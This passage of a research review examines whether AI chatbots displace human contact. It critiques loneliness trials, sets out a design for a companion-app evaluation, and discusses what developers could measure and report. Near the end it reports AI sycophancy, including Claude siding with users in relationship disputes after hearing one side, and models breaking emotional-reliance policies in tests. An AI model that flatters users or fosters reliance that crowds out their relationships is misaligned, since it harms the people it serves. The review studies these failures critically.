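The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect an effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times the reduction in loneliness they found, which was about 0.1. They could detect this smaller effect because they measured loneliness up to five times per person. The estimate has a margin of error of about 0.09, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.19. An estimate much below 0.09 would not have been statistically significant, so if the true effect is 0.05, the trial could have detected it only by overestimating it.

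The researchers also departed from their registered plan, which was to compare the groups at the end of the two weeks, adjusting for each person's score at the start. Their main analysis instead averages over all the surveys taken during the break and adjusts for demographic traits. They disclosed the change and report that the planned comparison, weighted to allow for drop-out, gave estimates of similar size and direction. Leaving out the demographic traits also made little difference, so the choice of model probably did not create the effect.

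Unequal drop-out is a more serious worry. By the end of the fortnight, 14% of the two-week group had left and 26% of the one-day group, presumably because the first group would earn $80 for staying off AI and the second only $5.71. The bias could go either way. If the extra people who left the control group had become much lonelier, the trial understates the benefit of the break. But they may have been busy, sociable people for whom the surveys were no longer worth the trouble. Say that for every 100 people in the control group, 74 stayed and an extra 12 left whose loneliness had fallen by 0.5 standard deviations more than that of the people who stayed. Including them would lower the control group's average by

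0.5 × 12 / (74 + 12) ≈ 0.07

and reduce the effect of the break from 0.10 to 0.03.

Zhao and colleagues used every survey that people completed before dropping out. As a check, they gave extra weight to people who resembled those who had dropped out. As in the Character.AI panel, such corrections don't account for changes in people's social lives that made them stop answering.

Most of the outcomes were self-reported, and participants in the two-week group knew that they had given up AI for longer, which may have affected their answers. Two weeks after the break, they reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the control group did. Yet among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or minutes. The records vary too much to rule out a real difference. But if people who took the long break exaggerated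 how far they had cut down on AI, they may also have exaggerated how much less lonely they felt.

The lasting reduction in loneliness is therefore harder to interpret than the one during the break. Perhaps people kept up the contacts they had revived. The larger figure for the lasting reduction (0.16, compared with 0.10) is not evidence that the benefit grew, because it comes from fewer people and a different calculation, and the margins of error overlap.

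Like any deactivation experiment, the trial covers only people willing to stop for the payment offered. Of the 7,900 ChatGPT users the team screened, 1,250 qualified. Of those in the two-week group who finished, 81% never broke the rules, so the effect of a complete break may be somewhat larger than the table shows. OpenAI funded the participants' compensation through a research grant but had no role in the design or analysis.

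### Displacement through practical help

Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces people as a source of help, which could explain why people who mostly used ChatGPT for work and errands saw more of others without it. When asked how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the people who took the long break mentioned turning to others for something they would have asked AI for, such as a recipe from a relative or ideas from a colleague. A larger share, 18.8%, described seeking out company or spending longer in conversation, and 9.2% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. Another 42% noticed little or no change. These are users' own accounts, so they may understate small changes that people don't remember.

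This kind of displacement is easy to overlook because the chatbot can substitute for only part of the conversation it replaces. Suppose a man rings his mother to ask how long to roast a chicken. She answers in one minute, and they talk for another 14 about his sister's new job. If he asks ChatGPT instead, it provides only the one-minute answer, but he and his mother lose the whole 15-minute call. Under Himmelweit's principle of functional equivalence, a recipe service would not count as a rival to his mother, even though he rang her for cooking advice.

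It would also explain why the minutes people normally spent on AI did not predict how much the break reduced their loneliness. Someone who asks ChatGPT five quick questions a day may skip five conversations, while someone who spends two hours drafting a report with it would otherwise have worked alone. Another possible explanation is that people estimated their own minutes, and such estimates are inaccurate.

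AI could instead complement relationships by helping people finish work sooner, leaving them more time for one another. If so, the people who gave up AI for a fortnight should have worked longer and socialised less. Their working time did not change significantly, and if anything they socialised more. This is some evidence against the idea, but a fortnight may not be a fair test for people with fixed hours, who leave work at the same time even if they get less done without AI.

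The break reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of asking anyone else. But everyone took part in the same few months of 2026, so the people with the oldest accounts were also the earliest adopters, as in the HomeNet data. Early adopters may differ in other ways, for example by being more likely to work in offices with colleagues who can answer their questions. Account age was not randomized, so the results are consistent with either explanation.

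### Starting compared with stopping

| Trial | Participants | Assigned use and length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, first trial | 296 US adults after exclusions | One chat of 15 minutes | A person, YouTube or nothing | Less lonely straight afterwards |
| De Freitas and colleagues, second trial | 676 adults who completed the week | 15 minutes a day for 7 days | Loneliness questions only | Less lonely after each chat, with no sign of lasting relief |
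| Li and colleagues | 296 new students | Daily texting for 14 days | A fellow student or a journal | No better than a journal; the fellow student reduced loneliness |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | Replika, 10 minutes a day for 21 days | Word games | No overall effect |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | 5–10 minutes each weekday for 4 weeks | Colder versions of the chatbot | More attachment, no effect on social health |
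| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | Daily use for 4 weeks | Other voices and topics | No significant effect of condition |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 US adults | Flattering chatbot every other day for 3 weeks | Neutral chatbot | Less satisfied with human contact, no change in its amount |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults | A personal conversation a day for 28 days | Life as usual | Lonelier, with less time in person |
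| Zhao and colleagues | 625 US ChatGPT users | No AI assistants for 14 days | No AI assistants for one day | Less lonely, with more interactions in person |

In both the French trial and the ChatGPT trial, people had more contact with others when they used less AI. These are also the two trials that measured contact and compared AI use with something close to participants' ordinary lives. But they tested different effects, because Fréget and colleagues added personal conversations with AI to people's lives, whereas Zhao and colleagues mostly took away help with work and errands.

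Trials of starting and stopping could also have disagreed without either being wrong. Take a woman whose weekly time with other people would go as follows:

| Her use of AI | Minutes with other people per week |
|---|---|
| Never started | 600 |
| In her first month | 605 |
| After three years | 540 |
| After three years, then two weeks without it | 560 |

An adoption experiment would find a gain of 5 minutes in the first month, perhaps because the chatbot suggested places to go with friends, and report complementarity. A deactivation experiment three years later would find that stopping raises her contact by 20 minutes, and report displacement. Both would be correct. Neither would find the full loss after three years of use, which is

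540 − 600 = −60 minutes

because the adoption experiment ended before most of the loss occurred, and the deactivation experiment ended before most of the contact came back.

Stopping AI use reverses the effect of starting only if the effect is the same for new and long-standing users, the effect disappears once use ends, and both cases involve the same people using AI for the same purposes. Long-standing users benefited more in the ChatGPT trial, which is a reason to doubt the first condition. The loneliness result at follow-up is a reason to doubt the second. Most of the trials in the table do not meet the third.

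Adoption experiments are also becoming harder to run, because people who have not already started using AI are hard to find. A third of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the year before the trial. Asking such people to talk to a chatbot measures the effect of using AI more, or differently. That effect may be small even if the effect of using AI at all is large.

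The people who gave up ChatGPT could ask for help from colleagues and relatives who still had it, some of whom presumably looked up the answer there. If a whole office had stopped using it at once, everyone there would have had questions to ask and would have heard other people's, so contact might have risen by more than the trial found.

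## How to design a valid evaluation today

Starting to use a companion chatbot and stopping can have different effects, so a good evaluation should test both. Suppose researchers want to evaluate a companion app for adults, and its developer has agreed to control access and share usage logs.

### The estimand

Before recruiting anyone, the team writes down exactly what it will estimate.

| Component | Choice | Reason |
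|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults who have just signed up, and adults who have used the app weekly for at least a year | They chose the app themselves |
| Comparison | Using the app as they like, compared with no companion AI | A fixed daily session would measure the effect of following instructions |
| Period | The twelfth week | Friendships can take months to fade or revive |
| Main outcome | Minutes a day talking with people they know, in person or by phone or video | A call can replace a visit, but sitting near a stranger at work is not much of a relationship |
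| Summary | Difference between the groups' averages | It keeps the result in minutes |
| People who break the rules | They stay in their assigned group | Moving them would undo the randomisation |

Choosing what to compare the app with is the hardest decision. If people who lose the app move to a rival, the trial will measure the difference between two chatbots and miss any displacement that both cause. The team therefore asks the group without the app to avoid all companion AI. Everyone may still use ordinary assistants for practical tasks, because taking those away might increase contact with other people for a different reason, as in the trial by Zhao and colleagues.

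The main outcome excludes time spent together in silence, such as an evening watching television with a husband, so the team records that separately. The team also counts text messages separately, because ten messages spread over three hours have no obvious length in minutes.

### Who takes part

The team invites new users as they sign up. People who answer an advertisement for a chatbot study might never have looked for a companion app on their own, and the app could affect them differently.

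Before assigning anyone to a group, the team measures each person's support from family and friends with the six-item Lubben scale. It then divides both new and long-standing users into better-supported and less-supported halves, and randomises within each of the four sets. Zhao and colleagues did something similar with ChatGPT usage and account age.

Measuring support at the start of the study matters because the chatbot may change how much support people have. If the team measured it at the end, people who had lost friends because of the app would count as less supported, and the app might seem to harm only people who already had few friends. Long-standing users have this problem even at the start, since their support already reflects a year or more with the app. For them, the result can show who benefits from stopping now, but not who was most at risk when they began.

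Twelve weeks without a companion app could distress someone who depends on it. The team excludes people in crisis, so the results will not cover some of the most vulnerable users. Participants can return to the app at any time and keep answering the surveys.

### Creating a fair comparison

Researchers have several ways to compare people who have a chatbot with similar people who do not.

| Method | What differs between the groups | Main weakness |
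|---|---|---|
| Random encouragement | One group gets an incentive to use the chatbot | Many people ignore it |
| Delayed access | One group gets the chatbot or a feature later | The comparison ends when the other group gets it |
| Holdout | A random few go without a feature for months | It tests the feature, not the whole chatbot |
| Deactivation | One group stops for a time | It leaves out people who refuse to stop |
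| Outage | Some people suddenly lose access | It is usually short |
| Age restriction | People just under the limit lose access | The result applies only near that age |

In an encouragement design, everyone remains free to use the chatbot or not, but a randomly chosen group gets an incentive such as a free subscription. Suppose that 50% of this group use the chatbot, compared with 20% of the others, and that the group spends 6 minutes a week less talking with people. The effect on those whom the offer persuaded is

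−6 / (0.50 − 0.20) = −20 minutes a week

This calculation assumes that the offer affects contact only by changing who uses the chatbot. An offer that begins "Feeling lonely?" might violate that assumption by prompting some people to ring a friend instead. An encouragement design also needs about 11 times as many participants (1 / 0.30²) as a study in which everybody complies, because the offer changes what only 30% of people do. HomeNet had to abandon its experiment with free internet access for this reason. The French trial of personal AI conversations was close to an encouragement design, since the researchers could ask people to talk to AI but could not make them.

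Holdouts and delayed access suit developers, who can turn a feature on for some accounts and not for others. A holdout can run for a year, long enough to detect a friendship fading. But if the developer withholds only one feature, such as the chatbot's memory of past conversations, the result shows the effect of that feature, not of the chatbot as a whole. The trials that compared voice with text, or warmer chatbots with colder ones, have the same limit.

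Outages are unplanned, so users cannot prepare for them, but an outage that lasts an afternoon gives few people time to change their social lives. Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023 lasted a month. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used it to study programmers' output, which can change within a day.

Age restrictions let researchers study the effects of losing access to a chatbot over a longer period. In late 2025, Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s. Researchers could compare people a few months under 18 with people a few months over, who should otherwise be similar. But many people leave school at about that age, so researchers would also need to measure the gap between the two age groups before the rule and subtract it from the gap afterward. Teenagers who lie about their age would make any effect look smaller.

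The team's own study uses delayed access for new users and deactivation for long-standing ones, since both methods compare having the app with not having it. Half of the new users get the app immediately, and the other half get it after 12 weeks. Half of the long-standing users give it up for 12 weeks, and the other half give it up for one day.

The team offers both groups the same total payment because, in the ChatGPT trial, far more people dropped out of the group with the smaller bonus. People taking the long break earn their bonus by staying off the app, and the others earn theirs by completing their diaries.

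### The diary page

A standard time-use diary records the main activity, any simultaneous activity, the location and who else was present, and may also record the use of a phone or computer, according to UKRI's *Time-Use Resources for National Statistics (TURNS)*, a summary of a British research project. To study chatbots, the team adds one column for people in contact remotely and another for AI. Here is part of an invented participant's evening:

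| Time | Main activity | Also doing | People present | People in contact remotely | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00–18:40 | Cooking | Looking up a recipe | Husband | None | Practical help |
| 18:40–19:20 | Eating | Talking | Husband | None | None |
| 19:20–20:10 | Watching television | Texting | Husband | Sister | None |
| 20:10–20:50 | Chatting about her day | Nothing | None | None | Companionship |
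| 20:50–21:15 | Talking on the phone | Tidying up | None | Friend | None |

She was with other people for 130 minutes and talked with people for 65 minutes (40 over dinner and 25 on the phone). She also texted her sister during a 50-minute programme and spent 40 minutes with the companion. A diary that recorded only main activities would miss the conversation at dinner and the texts.

The AI column needs firm instructions, because someone who thinks of a companion chatbot called Luna as a friend might list her under "people present", and the team would then count the chatbot as human contact. Participants therefore enter AI only in the AI column and note whether they used it for companionship, personal advice or practical help. They can choose more than one purpose, since a request for advice may turn into a chat.

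The team also has to decide what counts as AI, because search engines and many other services now use it in ways people may not notice. The International Telecommunication Union's *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence* (2025) recommends that household surveys ask only about use that people are aware of. That suits this study, since people seeking companionship from an AI would almost certainly know they were using one.

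Entries in each diary column start and end independently of the other columns, so a conversation with the companion can begin halfway through a television programme and continue after the husband has gone to bed. *Time use diary design for our times* (2025) presents a digital diary that works this way. According to the paper, many online diaries instead repeat a series of questions for each activity and collect less information to reduce the burden on respondents.

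### How official diaries count chatbots

Official time-use diaries could provide a national benchmark, but companion chatbot use may be hard to identify in them. The American Time Use Survey's 2025 rules for socialising, leisure and telephone calls do not mention chatbots. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey (ATUS) Coding Rules* (2025), coders classify computer use by its purpose when they know it, so paying bills on a computer counts as financial management. The bureau's *ATUS 2025 Lexicon* (2025) applies the same principle to Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, classifying ordering groceries through it as grocery shopping and listening to the news on it as listening to the radio. Getting a chatbot's help with a college essay would presumably count as homework.

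A conversation for company has no such purpose. The closest rule covers online chat rooms, which coders count as leisure computer use, in the same category as browsing the web. Wallsten noted that online activities which had no category of their own when the survey began in 2003 generally end up there. But the code depends on how people describe what they did:

| What a companion user might report | How the rules would treat it |
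|---|---|
| "Using the computer" for leisure | Leisure computer use |
| "Talking", with nobody present and no mention of a telephone | Insufficient detail |
| "Talking on the phone", without specifying to whom | Telephone call |
| "Texting" | Same as a telephone call |

The last two descriptions could make time with a chatbot look like contact with another person. If someone stopped texting her sister and texted a chatbot instead, the survey might show no change.

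In July 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics proposed adding questions about AI to the American Time Use Survey for two years, starting in January 2027. It was still seeking clearance from the Office of Management and Budget, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026). The bureau's aims, as reproduced in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026), cover whether people use AI, for which tasks, how use differs between groups, and how it relates to time spent on work, education, household production and leisure, but they do not include companionship.

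The proposal is for a module, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Note to Reviewer* describes as a temporary set of questions at the end of the regular survey. A module would not by itself add a diary code for chatbot use. Researchers could still compare how much time AI users and non-users spend with other people, since the diary records who was present. This comparison would be useful as description but weak evidence of displacement, because it would be cross-sectional and cover only one day per person.

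Eurostat's 2018 guidelines for European diaries add a column for recording whether the person used a computer, smart device, the internet or similar technology during each activity. A woman would answer yes for both a video call to her mother and a chat with an AI companion, so the column alone cannot distinguish them. In Britain, the research organisation NatCen's activity list for an online diary (2024) includes a catch-all code for "other computer or laptop use". A review on NatCen's website recommends making activity codes as distinct as possible, which supports giving AI use its own code.

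### Logs, scales and timing

The diary measures contact with other people, and the developer's logs record when each session with the app began and ended. The team can check diary entries against the logs instead of relying on people's estimates of their app use, and it does not need the text of anyone's conversations. ESCoE's *Tracking time in a digital world* describes a similar proposal from the Centre for Time Use Research to combine diaries with app data or wearable sensors.

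The app's logs cannot show whether people switched to a rival app. Zhao and colleagues blocked 36 AI websites in participants' Chrome browsers and checked their ChatGPT accounts for messages from any device, but both checks could have missed someone who used a different AI app on a phone. The team therefore also asks participants to share their phones' records of app use, and checks the diary's AI column for companionship.

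The team measures loneliness with the 20-item UCLA scale. A single question is quicker, but one careless answer can change a person's score, and some people are reluctant to call themselves lonely. The questions cover the past two weeks, and participants answer them at a fixed time rather than right after talking to the chatbot, when any relief may be temporary. The team also repeats the Lubben scale and asks participants to rate the quality of their conversations with other people.

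Participants keep the diary and answer the other questions during the week before the trial and again in weeks 6, 12 and 24. The first diary shows where each person started. Week 24 falls 12 weeks after the long break ends, so the last diary shows whether people who returned to the app kept up any contact they had gained. Some effects may appear only after the break ends. In the ChatGPT trial, people who had taken the long break did not differ significantly from the control group in how competent or autonomous they felt when it ended, but two weeks later they felt more competent and autonomous than the control group.

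Measuring contact in week 6 also lets the team check whether contact changes before loneliness does. Zhao and colleagues did this in an exploratory analysis. The long break's effect on loneliness at the end was partly associated with more time socialising a week into the break (−0.025 standard deviations) and more strongly with greater satisfaction with social interactions (−0.054). These figures came from separate models, so they should not be added together. The order of events gives some support to a causal explanation, but the researchers randomised the break, not the socialising, so something else, such as a friend's visit, could explain both changes.

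### Sample size

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, using a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Detecting 0.3 standard deviations takes about 175 people per group, and detecting 0.1 takes about 1,570, because an effect one third as large needs nine times as many people.

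The team plans for an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, roughly the size of the fall in loneliness in the ChatGPT trial. If people's average daily conversation time has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, this effect is 6 minutes a day, or 42 minutes a week. That is about one long phone call, and a smaller effect would probably matter less to most people.

Measuring everyone beforehand reduces the number needed. If the correlation between a person's first and later scores is r, adjusting for the first score multiplies the sample by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.7, that is

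1,570 × (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 800

If 20% of people drop out, the team has to recruit a quarter more:

800 / 0.80 = 1,000 per group

With two groups of new users and two of long-standing users, the study needs about 4,000 people. The ChatGPT trial lost 20% of its participants. Recruiting extra people makes up for the smaller sample, but it doesn't correct any bias that arises if more people drop out of one group than another.

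The correlation of 0.7 depends on keeping the diary for a full week. Suppose that one day's conversation time has a correlation of only 0.3 with another day's. For averages over seven days, the correlation rises to

(7 × 0.3) / (1 + 6 × 0.3) = 0.75

provided that people's habits stay the same and the days vary independently. A single day before and after would reduce the sample by only 9%.

Comparing the app's effect on different kinds of people takes far more participants than measuring its overall effect. With 1,000 people in each group, the team could detect an overall effect of 0.1 among new users, but could detect a difference in effect between the better-supported and less-supported halves only if it were about 0.2 or larger. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take four times as many people. The team should therefore not treat a non-significant difference between the two halves as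 evidence that the app affects them equally.

### Friends and partners

Before randomisation, each participant names the people they talk to most, up to three, leaving out anyone who uses a companion chatbot. In each diary week, the team invites these people to answer a short survey on how long they talked with the participant, how long they talked with anyone else, and how lonely they felt. If participants named them after randomisation, those with the app might name only the friends they had kept.

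Surveying participants' partners gives the team a second account of the same conversations. If participants who gave up the app report more time with their partners but the partners do not, the participants may be reporting what they expected to happen. But partners will often know who has the app, so expectations can also affect their answers.

The surveys also capture losses that an average over users misses. Suppose a man talks with his wife 30 minutes less each week after he gets the app, and she makes up 10 minutes by calling her sister. The trial's main outcome would include only his 30-minute loss, but his wife has also lost 20 minutes. Participants with nobody to name for the surveys stay in the main trial, because excluding them would remove some of the people most likely to want a companion.

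None of this shows what would happen if a whole circle of friends took up the app. For that, researchers would have to randomise entire circles. People in the same circle tend to have similar social lives, so each extra member adds less information than a stranger would. With five people in each circle and a correlation of 0.2 between members, the sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8

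or from 1,000 to 1,800 per group. It would make sense to run the simpler trial first.

### What would count as displacement

The team sets its rules for interpreting the main outcome before seeing any data. The effect is always the amount of human contact people have when they use the app minus the amount they have when they don't. Among long-standing users, that is the average for those who continued minus the average for those who stopped.

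| 95% confidence interval for the effect, in standard deviations | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Entirely below 0 | Displacement |
| Entirely above 0 | Complementarity |
| Includes 0 and stays between −0.1 and +0.1 | Neither, to any important degree |
| Includes 0 and extends beyond −0.1 or +0.1 | Inconclusive |

In a trial of this size, the interval extends about 0.07 either side of the estimate. An estimate of −0.01 would count as neither displacement nor complementarity, while an estimate of −0.05 would be inconclusive, since the true effect could be anything from −0.12 to +0.02. If the app had no effect, the result would be "neither" only about 60% of the time. A team that expects no effect should recruit about a third more people, which would raise that to 80%.

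The quality of human contact can also change. If people talk with others for as long as before but find the conversations less satisfying, the app has displaced quality. If they talk less but enjoy it more, the team should report both changes, because there is no formula for weighing one against the other. A fall in loneliness alone counts as neither displacement nor complementarity.

If new users lose no contact with other people in 12 weeks but long-standing users gain some when they stop using the app, displacement may build up slowly, or the app may affect long-standing users more. The team could keep following the new users to find out which, but the delayed group will have the app by then, so there will be no fair comparison group without it.

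### Repeating and reweighting the study

A trial's result applies to one version of the app and one group of users, but the app and its user base can both change within months. The team should repeat the trial when the app begins to attract people unlike those in the trial, or when the developer changes how the app interacts with people, for example by letting it remember past conversations, speak aloud or send the first message. An update that only improves the model's coding may not need a new trial.

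Instead of waiting for such a change, the team could recruit 250 new users per group every three months. After a year it would have its 1,000 per group and could start to check whether the effect was drifting. Comparing one full year with the next, it could reliably detect only a large drift, of about 0.14 standard deviations or more.

If the effect changes, either the model or the users could be responsible. The developer can help separate these causes by keeping the old version running and randomly assigning some of the next year's new users to it. Both groups sign up at the same time, so a difference between them comes from the version. A difference between the old version's new users in that year and those in the year before must come from something else, such as who signed up or how many of their friends now use chatbots.

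When only the mix of users has changed, the team may be able to reweight the old result:

effect in the new population = sum of (share of each kind of user × effect on that kind)

Say that the app reduced conversation by 20 minutes a week among better-supported new users and by 5 among less-supported ones. The trial had equal numbers of each, so its average was −12.5. If only 20% of this year's new users are better supported, the estimate becomes

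0.20 × (−20) + 0.80 × (−5) = −8 minutes a week

The margin of error grows by about 17%, because the estimate now depends mostly on half of the sample.

Reweighting assumes that less-supported users today respond as less-supported users did in the trial. It can correct for a difference in support, but not for differences in traits that the team never measured. It also cannot estimate effects on groups that were not in the trial, such as 16-year-olds if the app opens to them after a trial of adults.

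## What developers could report

Developers control access to their chatbots and hold the usage logs, so they could run a trial like the one above more easily than anyone else. The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have published mostly describe how much of the use is social or emotional and how their models respond in tests, rather than the effects such a trial would measure.

### How much use is social

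According to The New York Times, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before it began working with researchers at MIT in 2024. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to check more than 3 million conversations in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode for signs such as seeking support or expressing affection, so that nobody had to read them. Among about 6,000 heavy users of voice, most rarely or never triggered a typical classifier. The top tenth triggered one regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

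Later publications give shares of all use. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers about 4.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 639,000, each from a different user. OpenAI and academic economists sorted ChatGPT messages by topic and purpose for a 2025 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. OpenAI gives the paper's figure for purpose, and United Nations University summarises its figures for topic. The figures on attachment come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

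| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations University, on ChatGPT | Messages about relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| United Nations University, on ChatGPT | Messages for games or role-play | 0.4% |
| OpenAI, on ChatGPT | "Expressing", which includes reflection, exploration and play | 11% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Conversations motivated by emotional or psychological needs | 2.9% |
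| Anthropic, 2025 | Conversations for companionship or roleplay | Under 0.5% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Conversations seeking personal guidance | About 6% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Weekly users showing possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Messages showing the same | 0.03% |

The shares range from 0.03% to 11% largely because they count different things. Even for a single kind of use, the unit matters. Suppose that companionship makes up 0.5% of conversations, but that these last an hour on average and all others last five minutes. Its share of hours is then

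(0.5 × 60) / (0.5 × 60 + 99.5 × 5) ≈ 5.7%

Displacement through lost time depends on hours, so a share of conversations could make it look about a tenth as important as it is.

OpenAI's 0.15% also covers only one week. If the same people show signs of attachment every week, the figure for a year is still 0.15%, but if different people show them each week, it could be as high as 52 × 0.15% = 7.8%. The first would mean that a small group has a lasting attachment, and the second that brief attachment is common. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how many of the people it flags in one week are flagged again a month later.

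Rare behaviour is also hard to count. OpenAI acknowledges that its detection system has to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases. If 100 of 100,000 users are unhealthily attached, a system that finds 80 of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, or about 70 people, would report 150 cases, or 0.15%. Nearly half would be mistakes. If engineers then cut the false alarms to 0.02%, the total would fall to about 100, and the published rate would drop by a third without any change in how people felt about the chatbot. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

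Long conversations raise a similar problem. When Phang and colleagues applied their classifiers to a trial, they flagged a whole conversation if any one message triggered the classifier. They note that this can produce more false positives in long conversations. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of messages and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 4% of four-message conversations but about 40% of 50-message ones. Heavy users who have long conversations would seem more emotional even if they discussed nothing emotional. The researchers ran a separate analysis to adjust for this, and a company publishing such figures every year would need to do the same.

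None of these shares describes use of Character.AI or Replika. Anthropic cautions that services built for roleplay or companionship may see very different patterns. Almost all the chat histories that Character.AI users donated to Zhang and colleagues included companionship, which suggests that the patterns do differ.

### How models respond in tests

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its new models. Its definition of concerning use includes exclusive attachment to the model "at the expense of real-world relationships", which is close to displacement. In OpenAI's example of a good reply, the chatbot says it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them". But the test assesses only what the model writes. It doesn't measure what happens to users' relationships, such as whether a lonely user contacts anyone after reading that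 reply.

In the version of the test that OpenAI used in 2026, software plays a difficult user over a long conversation, and a grader checks every reply against OpenAI's policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the share of replies that complied:

| Model | Emotional reliance score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.857 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.953 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.985 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.915 |
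| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.953 |

A score of 0.953 means that about one reply in 21 broke the policy. OpenAI makes the test conversations hard on purpose, so this rate can't be used to estimate how many ChatGPT users receive such replies. The scores are more useful for comparing models, and they show that a newer model can do worse than an older one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

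The tests also depend on what counts as a good reply. Clinicians who judged replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins. The policies also differ by age. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, OpenAI trains its models not to present themselves to teenagers as a substitute for real-world relationships. On a set of hard cases for under-18s, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 for emotional reliance, which was not significantly different from the earlier models' scores.

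A test score can also change without a matching shift in real conversations. In the same update, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on simulated conversations about self-harm, but that the company saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with actual users. OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy.

Anthropic has measured sycophancy, which is more directly linked to human relationships. Its classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations seeking personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. In some, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues linked flattery to lower satisfaction with human contact, so this rate is a better-supported warning sign than most figures a developer could take from its logs. Anthropic then trained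 its next models on invented relationship problems. When the subject was relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered the user about half as often as Opus 4.6 in a test that started from real conversations in which earlier models had done so.

User ratings would be a poor substitute for these tests. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might distort people's beliefs, judge for them or act in their place. Severe cases were rare, but rates were higher when people discussed their relationships. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs were more likely than average to receive a thumbs-up. A developer that reported user satisfaction as evidence of social benefit might therefore be counting harmful conversations as beneficial.

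### Why logs cannot show displacement

Time spent and retention, meaning whether people keep using an app, don't show whether it displaces or complements human contact. Both measures would be identical for two women who each talk to a companion app for 40 minutes every evening for a year. Yet the app could displace contact for one, who used to spend that time on the phone to her sister, and complement it for the other, who used to watch television and has since joined a choir because the app persuaded her to.

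A fall in use is also hard to interpret. Someone who deletes the app may have made friends and no longer need it, or may have switched to a rival app and use it twice as much. A company that cut hours of use to reduce displacement could also cut use that helps people's relationships.

The text of conversations adds only limited evidence. Anthropic's 2025 study describes emotional conversations with Claude as typically "seeking advice rather than replacing human connection". But people also connect by seeking advice, as the ChatGPT users who went back to asking relatives for recipes found. Anthropic's 2026 study is more careful, noting that transcripts cannot show whom users "would have asked instead". In that study, 22% of people mentioned having sought help elsewhere, including from family, friends and professionals, but the rest may also have done so without mentioning it.

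Logs can also make a feature seem to cause behavior that comes from the kind of people who choose it. On ChatGPT, most of the classifiers used by Phang and colleagues flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations. When the researchers assigned voice or text at random, they found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional conversations. They suggest that people who want emotional engagement choose voice. A company that relied only on its platform's logs might have redesigned the voice without making conversations less emotional.

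### Candidate metrics

Developers could still publish much more than they do. The table sets out seven candidates.

| Metric | What it shows | What it misses | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users and of hours in social use | How many people use the chatbot socially, and how much | Whom they would otherwise have talked to | Classify companionship as entertainment |
| Share of all hours that comes from the heaviest 5% of users | Whether an average hides a small group of intensive users | Whether those users lose contact | Count each device as a separate user |
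| Sessions after midnight or longer than two hours | Use that may cut into sleep or evenings with others | Shift workers, and people with nobody awake to talk to | Count a new session after every break reminder |
| How often the model encourages or discourages contact with people | A behaviour that the developer can change | Whether users follow the advice | Add "talk to a friend" to every reply |
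| How the model replies when a user says goodbye | Whether the reply prolongs the conversation | Pressure to come back later | Let the user go, then send a notification |
| Change in human contact against a holdout group | Displacement or complementarity | Losses among users' friends, and switching to rivals | Withhold only a trivial feature |
| Results by age, tenure and prior support | Which users gain and which lose | Differences within each group | Choose the groups after seeing the results |

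Only the comparison with a holdout group, in which a few randomly chosen users go without the chatbot or one of its features, measures displacement. The other measures describe exposure or behaviour that might lead to displacement.

Encouragement of human contact is hard to score. Someone with a violent partner may need a suggestion to see less of that person, and a grader that rewarded every mention of friends and family would mark that reply down. Sharma and colleagues also found conversations in which Claude wrote romantic messages for a user over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, with instructions on when to send each one. A classifier might count these conversations as support for human contact, and a diary would record the messages as texts to another person. Yet some users who had sent messages written by Claude regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A useful metric would distinguish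 replies that suggest talking to a friend from replies that write the user's messages for them.

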